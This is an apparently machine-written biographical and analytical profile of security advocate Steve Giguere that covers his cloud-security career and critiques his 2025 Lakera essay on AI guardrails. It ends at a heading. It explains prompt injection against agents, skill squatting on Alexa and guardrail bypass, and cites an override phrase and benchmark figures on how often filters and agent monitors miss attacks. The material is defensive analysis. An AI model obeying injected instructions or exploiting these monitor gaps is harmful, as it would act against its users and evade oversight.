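# Steve Giguere: from cloud and DevSecOps advocacy to AI security at Lakera

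## Career from embedded software to AI security

Steve Giguere, also known as Stephen Giguere, is a developer advocate in computer security. Companies employ developer advocates to teach developers about technical subjects, usually ones their products address. For some years Giguere focused on the security of cloud computing, where companies run their software on machines rented from providers such as Amazon. By July 2025 he had moved to AI security and was working for Lakera, which sells protection for applications that run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn to predict text and that companies use to answer questions.

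Giguere draws on his career when he argues about AI security. Lakera (2025) billed one of his first events at the company as "AI Security Is Application Security". Application security, or AppSec, is the work of finding and preventing weaknesses in software applications. He had been doing it for about a decade, for several companies that each sold a security product.

### Programming and static analysis

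Giguere gave the fullest account of his early years in a July 2023 interview on The Application Security Podcast, titled *Steve Giguere*. As a 16-year-old in the 1980s, he gave himself a teacher's privileges on his high school's computer system and changed everyone's password to the name of a dog. The school temporarily threw him out, and he went on to an adult high school that happened to teach the programming language C.

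Giguere spent the 1990s writing code, first in C, then C++, then Java. Much of it was embedded software, which runs inside devices such as aircraft and cars. He worked in aerospace, where a fault can bring down a plane, and says this got him interested in software quality. He then worked in telecoms and automotive. Two conference biographies, OWASP's *Stephen Giguere* and SANS's *Stephen Giguere*, list the same three industries but give no employers or dates. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so these two add little independent support.

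His interest in quality took him to Coverity, which made a static analysis tool that checks code for faults without running it. The tool reads the source code, traces the paths a program could take, and flags possible problems, such as places where text typed by a stranger could reach a database as a command. Synopsys, a chip-design software company, bought Coverity, and Giguere worked under the Synopsys name for "several years", according to Arrested DevOps' *The Reality of DevSecOps With Steve Giguere* (2021). In a 2022 interview, which Nicholls summarized in *Supply Chain Security Was a Hot Topic at KubeCon EU Valencia*, he said he had worked for security vendors for eight years, which suggests he started around 2014.

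Synopsys was also buying other security firms. Giguere recalled Black Duck, Codenomicon (whose specialists found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software) and the consultancy Cigital. He therefore saw most of what the industry then considered application security. HuffPost's undated contributor page, *Steve Giguere*, describes him as a lead engineer at Synopsys who encouraged firms to catch defects early in development. This practice is usually called DevSecOps, which means building security checks into writing, testing and releasing software.

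### Containers at Aqua Security and StackRox

He says he moved on because the tools stopped working. Around 2017 he was meeting teams that put their software into containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and managed them with Kubernetes, a system that starts, stops and connects containers across many machines. A scanner could find nothing wrong in the application's code while the container around it had a known vulnerability or an unsafe Kubernetes setting left it exposed. Splitting applications into many small services made the problem worse, because each service looked clean by itself and the weakness was in how they communicated.

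He went to two companies that sold answers to this problem. The first was Aqua Security, where he was a DevSecOps engineer and hosted the company's podcast, *BeerSecOps*. He was probably there by 2019 and certainly into 2020, since Podchaser's episode list includes one guest who had just won an award for 2019 and another who discussed the effects of the pandemic. By December 2020 he had moved to StackRox. Sessionize's *Steve Giguere*, his speaker page for DevSecOps Days UK that month, gives his title as "Directory of Community", presumably a slip for "Director". StackRox sold a Kubernetes security platform that covered software from build to live operation, according to SiliconANGLE (2019).

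His 2021 biography instead gives his title in both jobs as solution architect, which usually means someone who helps customers fit a product into their own systems. The titles are compatible if he did both kinds of work. They suggest that he gradually moved from engineering into advocacy through the podcasts, though no source says when the change happened.

### Bridgecrew and Palo Alto Networks

His next employer, Bridgecrew, sold security for infrastructure as code (IaC), the practice of describing servers, networks and permissions in text files that software turns into running systems. A developer who needs storage space writes a few lines describing it, and a tool such as Terraform creates it. If the file leaves out encryption, everything the tool creates from it may lack encryption. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging the Gap* (2021) warned that one bad template could produce hundreds of insecure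 resources, and cited the company's own threat researchers, who had found insecure settings in 63% of third-party templates.

Bridgecrew's product checked these files against hundreds of rules before deployment. Developers saw failures as they wrote the files or in comments on a proposed code change, sometimes with a fix. People in the field call this "shifting left" because it moves security checks to earlier stages of development, which are on the left of the usual diagram. The rules came from Checkov, a free open-source scanner that Bridgecrew had started and sold a platform around.

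Palo Alto Networks (2021) completed its purchase of Bridgecrew on March 2, 2021, for about $156 million in cash, and then built the technology into Prisma Cloud, its cloud security product. Giguere says he joined a start-up that a "behemoth" then bought, but he may have joined Bridgecrew around the time of the sale or shortly after. An undated notice, Red Hat's *OpenShift Commons Briefing Deterministic vs Probabilistic Security*, still lists him as StackRox's speaker while advertising a gathering on May 4 alongside the European KubeCon, the main Kubernetes conference, which matches the 2021 calendar. Red Hat had acquired StackRox in February 2021, according to Digitalisation World's *Introducing the open source StackRox community*. Red Hat could also have posted the notice well before May or left an old affiliation in it, and the discrepancy is only weeks or months.

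Giguere's career is better documented from October 22, 2021, when his Arrested DevOps biography listed him as a developer advocate at "Bridgecrew (by Palo Alto)". He was still with Palo Alto Networks in June 2024, when he appeared at OWASP's conference in Lisbon. In between, he earned the Certified Kubernetes Security Specialist qualification. He also wrote a book for O'Reilly on cloud native application protection platforms, which combine security checks on code, cloud settings and running systems.

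### The move to Lakera

His first dated appearance for Lakera, as Principal AI Security Advocate, was on July 30, 2025, about thirteen months after the Lisbon conference. He may have held another job in that time. AbeBooks' *Stephen Giguere*, an undated author biography, lists him as "Chief AI Advocate at Stealth AI". A second Sessionize speaker profile, also titled *Steve Giguere*, gives the same job title and places him in Toronto, but lists no employer. Its topics include Kubernetes and infrastructure as code as well as AI and LLMs.

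"Stealth AI" could be a placeholder rather than a company's name, since start-ups that have not yet announced themselves often say they are "in stealth". He probably went from Palo Alto Networks to this role and then to Lakera, but that order is inferred from the job titles. It is not known when he left Palo Alto Networks, what, if anything, Stealth AI made, or when he joined Lakera.

David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021, and it has headquarters in Zurich and San Francisco. Its main concern is prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attack works because a model receives the operator's instructions and all other text as one stream, and cannot reliably distinguish which instructions to follow. A customer-service chatbot with access to company records might reveal them in response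 to a cleverly worded request. The danger is greater with AI agents, which can take actions through tools as well as produce text, because a successful injection can make them send an email or delete a file.

Lakera makes a guardrail, a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks what breaks a policy. In *Lakera snags $20 million*, Goldman (2024) reported for Fortune that the company's customers included Dropbox and Citi and that its total funding had reached $30 million. Haber told Goldman that Lakera used its own models for the filtering because using ChatGPT to secure ChatGPT was a "terrible idea". The company also runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick an AI, and their attempts give it a steady supply of new attacks for updating its defenses. By March 2025, Watts (2025), a Lakera product manager, was describing the business in *Lakera*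 as "runtime security for agents at scale".

The shift to runtime changed Giguere's subject. Bridgecrew mostly checked text files before anything ran, and a rule about encryption gives the same result each time it is applied to the same file. Lakera has to judge live messages in ordinary language, which an attacker can reword endlessly, so experience with Bridgecrew's problem does not automatically carry over.

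Lakera was also soon acquired. On September 16, 2025, Check Point, a large Israeli security company, announced an agreement to buy it (Check Point, 2025). The deal closed on October 22, according to the company's third-quarter results (Check Point, 2025), and Check Point later put the price at about $190 million in net cash. The RSA Conference, a large security industry event, lists Giguere under Check Point, but his exact title in 2026 is unclear.

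### Community work and commercial interest

Alongside these jobs, Giguere co-organized DevSecOps London Gathering, a monthly meetup where people share their experience of bringing security into software delivery. He also co-hosted its podcast, DSO Overflow. Michael Man founded the meetup, and Giguere interviewed him for the Aqua podcast in Aqua Security's *DevSecOps London Gathering*. Giguere also had a personal blog and podcast called Codifyre, as well as a Continuous Security Podcast that began at StackRox. He later had a YouTube channel, wired_in.

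His volunteer work also involved vendors. The DevSecOps London Gathering listed Prisma Cloud, his employer's product, and Sysdig, another cloud security company, as sponsors of an evening he hosted on attacking and defending Kubernetes. A third vendor, Veracode, provided the room. Vendor support is ordinary for technical meetups, which need funding for expenses such as drinks.

An advocate's day job mixes teaching and selling more thoroughly. In *Live from re:Invent 2021!*, Johnson and Giguere (2021) chatted over beers at Amazon's cloud conference about a new Amazon processor, private 5G networks and Checkov. The webcast's description ends with a pitch for Bridgecrew. Palo Alto Networks advertised another session, in which Giguere taught infrastructure security by demonstrating Checkov. Viewers of such a session learn something useful for free, while the employer gains an audience that has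 seen the tool at work and understands the problem in the terms its product addresses.

Giguere has been fairly open about his commercial interest in what he promotes. In the 2022 interview he said that hearing from users was a "reality check" for someone from a vendor, and he called supply chain security "a bit of a self-serving subject" because Bridgecrew was working on it. A year later he recommended Checkov to podcast listeners and called the plug "gratuitous". He also praised Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua, which by then was a competitor, and this suggests that he probably wasn't only trying to sell his own company's products.

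Still, his criticism of the industry in each job has matched what his employer sold. The overlap is close at Lakera, where the agenda for his July 2025 event began with myths about AI security and ended with a look at Lakera Guard, the company's filter. An advertisement for the same product appears beside his August 2025 essay, *From Alexa Mishearing You to AI Agents Acting on It* (Giguere, 2025). His case against keyword filters favors the kind of filter Lakera makes, and his call for a new way to score flaws in AI agents could give buyers a reason to spend more on protecting those agents.

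Giguere's views may have led him to Lakera, rather than the job shaping his views. By his account, he left Synopsys after losing faith in a set of tools, then looked for a company that was building different ones. He could have picked Lakera for the same reason. That would make him sincere, but he could still be wrong. An advocate also has little reason to dwell on cheaper alternatives or cases where the product fails.

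When Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera, it reported that Lakera had a detection rate above 98%, a false positive rate below 0.5% and a delay of under 50 milliseconds. It did not describe the attacks used to measure the detection rate, and a filter that catches 98% of familiar attacks may catch far fewer of those designed to get past it. Even at a false positive rate of 0.5%, an application that handles a million harmless messages a day would wrongly block 5,000 of them.

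## Cloud security work at Bridgecrew and Palo Alto Networks

In July 2023, Giguere argued on The Application Security Podcast that application security was too narrow. It mostly meant checking the code that a company's developers wrote, and he wanted it to also cover everything the code runs inside and everything it passes through before release. He called this broader subject "cloud application security", though he wasn't sure it existed yet and would rather not have needed the term.

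### Widening application security

His argument starts from the problem that had put him off his old tools at Synopsys. Small services that look clean when scanned alone can still be unsafe together. For example, a shop's ordering service might answer any request that names a customer, because its developers assume a separate login service has already checked who is asking. Neither service contains a faulty line of code, but an attacker who can contact the ordering service directly can skip the login and read every customer's orders.

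Giguere now discussed the risks from permissions and the cloud account itself, as well as those from containers and Kubernetes. A developer who packages code in a container also chooses parts of the operating system around it, often without any training in infrastructure. In many companies, separate teams manage these layers and rarely talk to each other. He said he had called meetings in the financial sector at which a client's development, security and cloud staff introduced themselves to one another.

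He concluded that all of these layers belong to application security, and he chose "Everything is application security" when asked what he would put on a billboard at a security conference.

Chris Romeo, one of the hosts, suggested that the problem was shrinking because cloud providers now switch on many protections by default. Giguere agreed that this was progress. Providers could make encrypted storage the default, for example, because most customers were already turning encryption on. But he said developers still have to know which defaults apply and whether they have changed since last year. Even so, tracking defaults is less work than securing each layer by hand.

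Giguere would first secure the delivery pipeline, the chain of automated steps that builds, tests and releases software, to make sure it "isn't going to be the problem". He would then secure the place where the software will run, and train developers along the way. He doubted that anyone starting afresh should begin by buying a static analysis tool, as Synopsys had when it started its application security business.

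The reason he gave was a run of attacks that tampered with software on its way to users. *Cloud Native Application Protection Platforms*, the O'Reilly book he later co-wrote with Miles and Smith, describes the best-known case. Attackers got into SolarWinds' development systems and hid a backdoor in Orion, its IT management software. SolarWinds then signed the altered program with its genuine certificates and sent it to thousands of organizations as a routine update.

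An attack like that can compromise everything a company ships, however carefully its developers write code, but that doesn't mean every company should start there. Miles and colleagues themselves call badly configured infrastructure and networks the most common way in, so a company with an exposed database should probably fix that first. Giguere's order makes more sense for a company with nothing running yet, which is the case he was describing.

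He was less clear about where application security ends. An automated pipeline step may use a container, which needs checking, or a ready-made component that uses other components. He called this "turtles all the way down." The broad definition also suited his employer, Palo Alto Networks. He told the hosts that his whole division was about to become the company's application security division.

### Reachability

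Checking more layers produces more warnings, so a team needs a way to decide which to deal with first. Giguere's answer was reachability, meaning whether an attacker can get to a flaw. His example was SQL injection, in which a database runs text entered by an outsider as a command.

The shop might have this flaw in two places, its public search page and an internal service that produces monthly sales reports. A static analysis tool that scans only the code would report two equally serious problems. The infrastructure files show that the search page accepts traffic from the internet, while the reporting service accepts requests only from one scheduled job, which sends the same text every month. The shop should fix the search page first because anyone on the internet can attack it, while an attacker would have to break into the network and take over the job to attack the reporting service.

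With infrastructure as code, a team can work this out before anything is running, because the files describe which services will be exposed to the internet. This is the strongest part of Giguere's case for a wider definition. If a team needs the infrastructure files to judge a flaw in the code, it makes little sense to treat those files as another department's responsibility.

Reachability can change, however. One edited line could open the reporting service to the internet and make its flaw urgent, even if the flawed code stays the same. A team that sets a flaw aside as unreachable therefore has to check again whenever the infrastructure changes. The files also have to match what is running, and they won't if someone has changed a setting by hand.

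When the hosts asked for his most controversial opinion, Giguere said, "Most SAST tools suck." He had worked on this kind of product, static application security testing, at Coverity. He complained that many of these tools are too noisy, focus on the number of findings, ignore context and weren't designed to work with other tools. He gave no figures for the noise. He didn't want to abandon static analysis, since Checkov is a static analysis tool, and he hoped someone would build a smarter SAST tool.

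### Finding leaked secrets with Checkov

Checkov deals with one kind of noise by testing what it finds. In *Shift Left Secrets Security*, Giguere (2023) explained how this works for secrets, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other systems. Developers leak them by pasting them into code, making a private repository public, or even typing them into the message that describes a code change.

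Suppose a developer pastes a pair of Amazon credentials into a Terraform file, labels them `access_key` and `secret_key`, and uploads the file to GitHub. Checkov has three ways to spot them and a fourth step to test them:

1. It looks for known formats. Amazon's long-term access key IDs start with AKIA and have 20 characters, so the first credential matches a pattern.
2. It looks for telling words. The second credential has no such prefix, but its label contains the word "secret".
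3. It measures randomness. This can catch the second credential even if the developer has given it a harmless label such as `value2`.
4. It tries the credentials out. Checkov sends Amazon a request that changes nothing and sees whether Amazon accepts the pair.

Scanners commonly measure randomness with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the string. More varied characters give a higher score. Giguere's sample secret, `EuN21!HHvaS%JPTQU&cx`, scores about 4.2 bits per character. "The cat sat on a mat", written in lower case, is also 20 characters long but scores about 2.9. A scanner flags strings that score above some threshold.

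The methods partly make up for one another's weaknesses. A password such as "summer2023" has no fixed format and isn't very random, so only its label reveals it. A file's checksum looks as random as a key but is harmless, so measuring randomness alone would raise false alarms. All three methods work better because a careless developer has no reason to disguise a key, unlike the attackers in Giguere's later writing on AI.

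The last step helps a team decide which leaked secrets to deal with first, roughly as reachability does for flaws in code. If Amazon accepts the keys, anyone who finds them can use them, so the team should act at once. If Amazon rejects them, someone has probably cancelled them already, and the warning can wait. The test only works on services it can reach, so it may not show whether a password for a database on a private network is still valid.

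Giguere advised cancelling a working key before doing anything else. Deleting the line that contains it isn't enough, because Git, which tracks changes to the code, keeps the old versions. The team should then find out what the key gave access to and search the logs for signs of misuse, such as virtual machines that nobody in the company started. After that, it can issue a new key and watch for services that break because they still use the old one.

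The article ends with an offer of a free trial of Prisma Cloud. The free Checkov already finds and tests secrets from the command line, and Prisma Cloud adds conveniences such as warnings on proposed code changes and a screen for monitoring many repositories.

### Adding ChatGPT to Checkov

Less than four weeks later, *ChatGPT and Checkov* (Giguere, 2023) described a new option for having ChatGPT suggest repairs for the problems Checkov found. It was apparently Giguere's first published piece on using a language model in security.

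Checkov still detected problems with its usual fixed rules. If the user supplied an OpenAI API key, it sent the code to ChatGPT and printed an explanation and a suggested fix next to its own warning. By default, it did this for at most five problems per scan to limit the cost. Each answer took about five to ten seconds.

In his first example, Checkov scanned a basic Kubernetes file and flagged it for identifying a container image by its tag, a label that someone can later attach to a different image. ChatGPT's reply recommended using the image's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, and explained how to find the digest and where to put it. Checkov's normal output gave the lines at fault and a link to documentation, so ChatGPT's explanation saved the developer some reading.

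He then asked ChatGPT to write the Terraform code for a "secure S3 bucket", a storage area on Amazon's cloud. The code passed seven of Checkov's checks and failed five. It failed one because it used basic encryption instead of Amazon's key management service, which gives the customer more control over the keys. When Checkov sent this failure back to ChatGPT, ChatGPT correctly explained the service's advantages and rewrote the code to use it.

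Giguere called the first attempt "decent". This was only one test of a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT wrote unsafe code even then. It does suggest a sensible division of labor, with a model writing the code and a scanner with fixed rules checking it. He did not report scanning the rewritten version, which would have shown whether the fix worked or had broken anything else.

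Giguere warned readers about cost, delay and confidentiality. Since ChatGPT has to receive the code to fix it, he told them to take precautions with code their company owns. He did not warn that a suggested fix might be wrong. For example, a rule that limits traffic to the wrong address range could pass Checkov's check and still lock out customers. He also did not mention that the code might contain the kind of secrets he had written about earlier that month.

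The article also doesn't discuss prompt injection. Developers often scan files that strangers wrote, and such a file could include a comment telling the model to recommend an unsafe setting. Giguere presented the language model as a helper and did not yet treat it as something an attacker might turn against its user.

### The book on cloud native application protection platforms

Giguere's longest work from this period is the September 2024 book he wrote with Russ Miles, a resilience engineering trainer, and Taylor Smith, an application security product manager. The book argues for the cloud native application protection platform (CNAPP), a term from the research firm Gartner.

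The case rests on teams sharing context. Miles and colleagues open with a call from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, telling a financial company that it has a breach and must not fix it yet. The developers check their code, the operations staff check their logs and the security engineers check their policies, but none of them find anything wrong. The cause involved a compromised software library, a setting that always fetched the library's latest version, and an employee who was about to leave. Someone who saw the library, the setting and the odd network traffic together might have caught it. The book presents this as a true story but doesn't name the company, so readers can't check it.

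Their account of Log4j is more useful. In December 2021 security researchers disclosed a severe flaw in this widely used Java logging library, and companies rushed to find their copies. One tool could find Log4j in running containers but couldn't trace where the containers had come from. Another found it in stored container images but didn't show whether anyone was using them. A third found it in the build process, though some tools of this kind missed copies inside other libraries. Staff had to match the three lists by hand and sometimes fixed the same problem more than once.

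A CNAPP is supposed to connect such lists. In another example, one tool reports a flaw in a virtual machine and a second reports sensitive records in a data store. Both warnings become far more serious if the machine has permission to read the store. This extends Giguere's reachability argument from code to data.

Palo Alto Networks had an interest in the conclusion because it sold Prisma Cloud as a CNAPP. The copyright page describes the book as part of a collaboration between O'Reilly and Palo Alto, and includes a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. The book uses a screenshot of Prisma Cloud to illustrate how a CNAPP works, and an advertisement near the front promotes a Palo Alto report in which 90% of respondents said the number of separate tools they used created blind spots.

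The argument still has merit, because anyone who had to trace Log4j through three unconnected tools would have wanted a single view. Its weak point is the assumption that connecting the information requires a single product. Miles and colleagues write that "only a CNAPP" can link the flawed machine to the sensitive data, but a company could also feed the results of several tools into one database and link them there. They more or less concede this in their final chapter, where they advise companies with too many tools to seek "consolidation or interoperability".

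Connecting tools from different vendors takes work, and a small security team may reasonably pay to avoid it. But a company that buys everything from one vendor inherits that vendor's blind spots in every layer and will find it harder to leave. The book has little about these drawbacks and no comparison between companies that use a platform and companies that use separate tools. Instead, it describes famous breaches, such as the 2019 theft of data on more than 100 million Capital One customers and applicants, and explains how a platform could have helped, though almost any security product looks good in hindsight.

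In his podcast interview, Giguere said that small companies understood the problem best, and he recommended free tools to start-ups with little money. If small companies do well because their developers and security staff already talk to each other, a large company won't get the same result just by buying a platform. The book devotes its last chapter to culture, but it credits the platform with making collaboration possible.

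Giguere's share of the book is hard to tell because the three writers mostly use "we", and a sidebar that opens "Steve here" contains only an anecdote about mistaking one security acronym for another. The passages on reachability, pipelines and noisy static analysis tools closely match what he said in 2023, so he probably influenced them. There is less reason to credit him with the short section on AI in chapter 8, because neither the podcast interview nor the two 2023 articles discuss how to protect an AI system from attack.

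That section divides an AI application into three parts:

| Part | What it includes | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supply chain | Models, software libraries, source data, prompt templates | Corrupt libraries, flawed models, data of unclear origin |
| Application stack | AI services, infrastructure, databases | Services exposed by mistake, badly configured data stores |
| Runtime | All exchanges between the application and the model | Prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, malicious output |

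The first two parts are close to ordinary cloud security. A company can check where a model came from, or whether a database is open to the internet, before anyone uses the application. Prompt injection is in the third part because the attack arrives in a message sent while the application is in use, and scanning the code beforehand can't reveal what that message will say.

Miles and colleagues list guardrail bypass alongside prompt injection, so they knew that attackers could get past filters. But they don't explain how either attack works or how a filter might tell a malicious message from a harmless one. They also recommend AI security posture management, a type of product that finds a company's AI models and monitors the data flowing through them, and they advise buying it as part of a platform.

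## The 2025 case against keyword filters for AI

In his July 2025 talk for Lakera, "AI Security Is Application Security", Giguere applied to AI the slogan he had imagined for a billboard in 2023, "Everything is application security".

According to Lakera's *AI Security Is Application Security* (2025), the hour-long talk had 25 seats for security architects and executives at the company's San Francisco office. The agenda included supply chain problems and leaked data, which he knew from his cloud work, along with prompt injection and the misuse of an agent's tools, which were newer subjects for him. He was also due to cover defenses, including red teaming, in which a company attacks its own system to find weaknesses.

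He explained his reasoning a week later in an essay that Lakera labels "Opinion", arguing that keyword filters can't protect AI systems and that mistakes in understanding language become dangerous once those systems can act.

### Skill squatting

Giguere opens with a comic video in which two Scottish men try to make a voice-controlled elevator understand "eleven". He then describes skill squatting, an attack on Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Other companies can publish Alexa apps, called skills, which users open by saying the skill's name. The attacker publishes a malicious skill whose name sounds like a real one. Giguere's example is a fake "Capital Won" that catches customers of the bank Capital One.

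He combines two studies from 2018. The term comes from *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018), which measured how often Alexa misheard single words. The researchers used recordings of 188 words by 60 speakers from six dialect regions of the United States. They sent each recording to Alexa 50 times because it sometimes gave different answers to the same one. Alexa recognized the word correctly 68.9% of the time.

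Many of the errors were scattered, which makes them hard to exploit. But Alexa misheard 24 of the words more than half the time, usually as the same wrong word. For example, it heard "coal" as "call" and "sail" as "sale". An attacker can name a skill after the wrong word and wait for people to ask for the right one.

Kumar and colleagues looked for predictable errors in recordings from half the speakers, then set up pairs of skills and tested them on recordings from the other half. The attack worked at least once for 25 of 27 pairs, and more than half the time for 18. Requests for "Coal" opened "Call" every time, but requests for "Main" opened "Maine" only 3.1% of the time. Some errors depended on the speaker's accent. Requests for "Fade" opened "Feed" 59% of the time for Mid-Atlantic speakers, compared with 14.7% for speakers overall.

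These tests took place in a developer environment, away from the public. "Capital Won" comes from *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, by Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018). They did publish on Amazon's real store, releasing four harmless skills that imitated a popular one for sleep sounds. About 2,700 people used them in a month, and some gave commands that made sense only for the original.

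Giguere writes that skill squatting "worked far too well". That fairly describes the experiments, but criminals don't seem to have used the technique much. Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?*, examined 90,194 skills and found no substantial abuse of it. Perhaps attackers had too little to gain from hijacking a skill, which would fit Giguere's argument that the danger depends on what the system can do.

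### When a misheard command becomes an incident

If a voice assistant mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" when setting a kitchen timer, dinner burns. If an AI agent makes the same mistake when told to pay a supplier fifteen thousand dollars, the company loses $35,000 unless it can recover the money. Giguere's examples of harmful agent actions are approving a payment, deleting a user's account and calling a tool the agent should never have used.

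The argument is sound, but Giguere exaggerates how harmless the older assistants were. He says the worst Alexa could do was order a stuffed elephant when someone wanted an alarm, but by 2018 Kumar and colleagues had already listed bank transfers among the uses of voice interfaces. Bispham's *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech* (2020) cites a case in which someone opened a house door from outside by shouting to Siri. The risk predates AI agents, but it has grown because they have more access and need less supervision.

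Giguere says he warned in 2019 that these errors would go from amusing to dangerous as AI gained capabilities. He very probably means *Our Devices Listening?* (2019), which Security Boulevard republished from his personal blog. His podcast, Codifyre, released the same piece on March 5 that year. In it he explains skill squatting and jokes that "source" and "sauce" sound the same when his British wife says them, but most of the piece is about whether phones eavesdrop on people to choose advertisements.

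The article contains no clear warning about giving AI more power. He comes closest when he remarks that rushing into "speech recognition based laziness might currently backfire". On eavesdropping, he asks "do we really care at the moment?" and expects regulation to deal with any abuse. Unless he had another article in mind, he remembers it as more prophetic than it was. Two months earlier, Laurence Pitt of Juniper Networks had given a sharper warning in SecurityWeek's *Skill Squatting*, writing that a squatted skill could extract passwords before running the command the user wanted.

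The 2019 piece contains a story that would have improved the 2025 essay. An Amazon Echo speaker activated by mistake during a family's conversation and misinterpreted part of it as a request to send a message. It prompted aloud for a contact and a confirmation, took more of the conversation as the answers, and sent someone a recording. In 2025 Giguere complains that Alexa opened skills without asking for confirmation, but this Echo's confirmation step failed because it relied on the same faulty speech recognition. An agent about to pay a bill would do better to ask for confirmation on a screen.

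### Why patterns catch keys but miss attacks

Giguere then moves from speech to text. He cites "Pronunciation Bypass", a technique disclosed by researchers at 0din.ai that gets restricted requests past keyword filters. He says a surprising amount of AI security still depends on lists of bad words and on regular expressions (regex), which describe patterns of characters. He compares this to stopping a chainsaw with an oven mitt.

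Two years earlier he had been recommending Checkov, which uses patterns to find leaked passwords and keys. The two positions are consistent. Amazon sets the format of its keys, and a key stops working if one character changes, but an attacker can change every word of a sentence and still get the same result from a language model. A ten-word request with three choices for each word can take 3^10 = 59,049 forms, even without changing the word order or language.

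Keyword filters also block harmless messages. If a shop's chatbot rejected every message containing "ignore my previous instructions", it would block a customer who had changed their mind about gift wrapping, while an attacker could use other words. Adding more phrases would catch a few more attacks but also block more harmless messages.

Bispham saw a similar conflict in voice assistants. Designers want them to respond to speech as flexibly and naturally as possible, but security specialists learn to distrust anything a user enters. A web form can require a date in a set format. A voice assistant with similar restrictions would be safer, but few people would want to use it.

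Fixed patterns are still useful in AI security. A company could scan its chatbot's replies for Amazon keys much as Checkov scans code, although this would miss a key that the model had rewritten in another form. *ChatInject* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI agents, describes Lakera's own product, Lakera Guard, as a combination of "proprietary AI detectors and rules".

Giguere doesn't name any product that relies on keywords alone or say how common such products are. Filters based on language models were already available, and researchers had published a review of them two months before his essay. Many buyers were therefore realistically choosing among filters of this kind, and the essay doesn't help them compare those.

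### His four remedies

Giguere's first remedy is the semantic guardrail, a filter that judges the intent behind a message. Developers train it on many examples of attacks, hoping it will recognize new wordings. Unlike Checkov, which applies fixed rules, the filter only estimates how likely a message is to be malicious, so someone has to decide how high that likelihood must be before the message is blocked.

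It is also the remedy that Lakera sells, and it wouldn't solve the problem he starts with. A request to pay a regular supplier $50,000 looks innocent even if the clerk said $15,000. The essay treats misheard commands and disguised attacks as one problem, but a misheard command gives the system the wrong meaning, while a disguised attack gets past the filter and the model interprets it as the attacker intended.

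His second remedy, comparing voice, text and context to check what someone meant, would help with the clerk, because a system could detect that the supplier's invoice was for $15,000. The suggestion resembles his earlier case for checking code and infrastructure together. *SkillFence* (2022) describes an earlier system that compared Alexa voice commands with the user's activity on the web and on their phone. It secured about 91% of the skills that users needed, but had a false acceptance rate of about 20%.

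The third is to test speech recognition with adversarial pronunciations, chosen to cause mistakes, which he calls "phonetic risk fuzzing". Fuzzing is an established method in application security, where testers feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs to see what breaks. Using it on accents and similar sounds was new for him, but Zhang and colleagues had already done something close to it in 2018. They built a scanner that compared how skill names are pronounced, and it found a squatting risk in 4,718 of 19,670 skills on Amazon's store. Such tests look only for mishearing, which is a weakness because Bispham also showed that Alexa could hear every word of an unrelated sentence correctly and still take it as a command.

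Finally, Giguere would limit what agents can do according to how confident they are in their input. Limiting permissions is basic cloud security, but making the limits depend on confidence is new. For instance, after an unclear request, an agent could read out an account balance but refuse to move money. Palacios-Castrillo worked on a related idea for voice assistants, ranking tasks by risk and asking how strictly the assistant should verify the speaker's voice for each one.

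But confidence isn't always a good guide. Alexa mistook "coal" for "call" so consistently that its confidence score might well have been high each time. Confidence is an even poorer guide to a typed prompt injection, because the agent can read the text perfectly.

### How reliable semantic filters are

The essay gives no measurements for these remedies. It says that Lakera Guard made text "relatively easy in practice to sandbox" and that voice, images and video now make the job harder. Independent tests in 2025 and 2026 suggest that text is still difficult.

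*SoK* (2025), the review that preceded his essay, used 203 prompt injections to test guardrails based on language models. Such attacks could stop a filter from working if it is itself a language model, but that didn't happen in these tests. However, *SoK* calls the guardrails' ability to filter out the injections "modest at best".

*ContextLure* (2026) includes a test of Lakera Guard on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. These are the results for the strongest form of attack in the comparison:

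| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.6% | 18.5% |
| Another injection detector | 6.2% | 28.2% |
| Lakera Guard | 16.5% | 19.6% |
| Telling the model to ignore outside instructions | 19.4% | 25.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21.6% | 26.0% |
| Marking off outside data | 27.6% | 23.0% |

Lakera Guard cut successful attacks by about 63%, which is useful but far below the detection rate of more than 98% that Check Point advertised. The two figures measure different things, though, and these attacks were designed to be hard to spot. A free warning in the model's instructions did nearly as well and let the agent complete more of its tasks. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

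Keyword patterns did surprisingly well in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), which tested eleven guards on legal contracts containing hidden instructions for an AI reviewer. No guard matched or beat a simple regex filter on every measure. Some flagged nearly every contract and others almost none. One guard, trained specifically on attacks hidden in documents, mostly detected that a contract had been edited but could not distinguish hostile edits from harmless ones.

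Contracts are probably an unusually hard case because they contain many legitimate commands and exceptions. The regex filter wasn't reliable either. But the result is awkward for Giguere's argument, which implies that a filter trained on language should easily outperform a regex filter.

Some semantic filters, like keyword lists, flag harmless messages because they contain words typical of attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports a test on messages like these. The filter Granite flagged 1.77% of those with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none.

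Better filters are appearing. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a filter that detected about 94% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its own rules, in a test with one model. The best rival detected 72%. The new filter also raised false alarms on 1.6% of harmless messages. The filter's own developers reported these figures, and jailbreaks are a different problem from instructions hidden in a document that an agent reads.

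Stronger AI models don't remove the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *SkillHarm* (2026) describes a test in which models watched an agent and decided whether to block each step. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% or 12% of successful attacks, depending on the type, but it blocked at least 40% of normal runs. Sonnet 5 interrupted fewer normal runs but missed between 36% and 44% of the attacks. Companies are unlikely to keep an agent that a guardrail stops in almost half of its normal runs, and they might turn the guardrail off.

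### Restricting what agents can do

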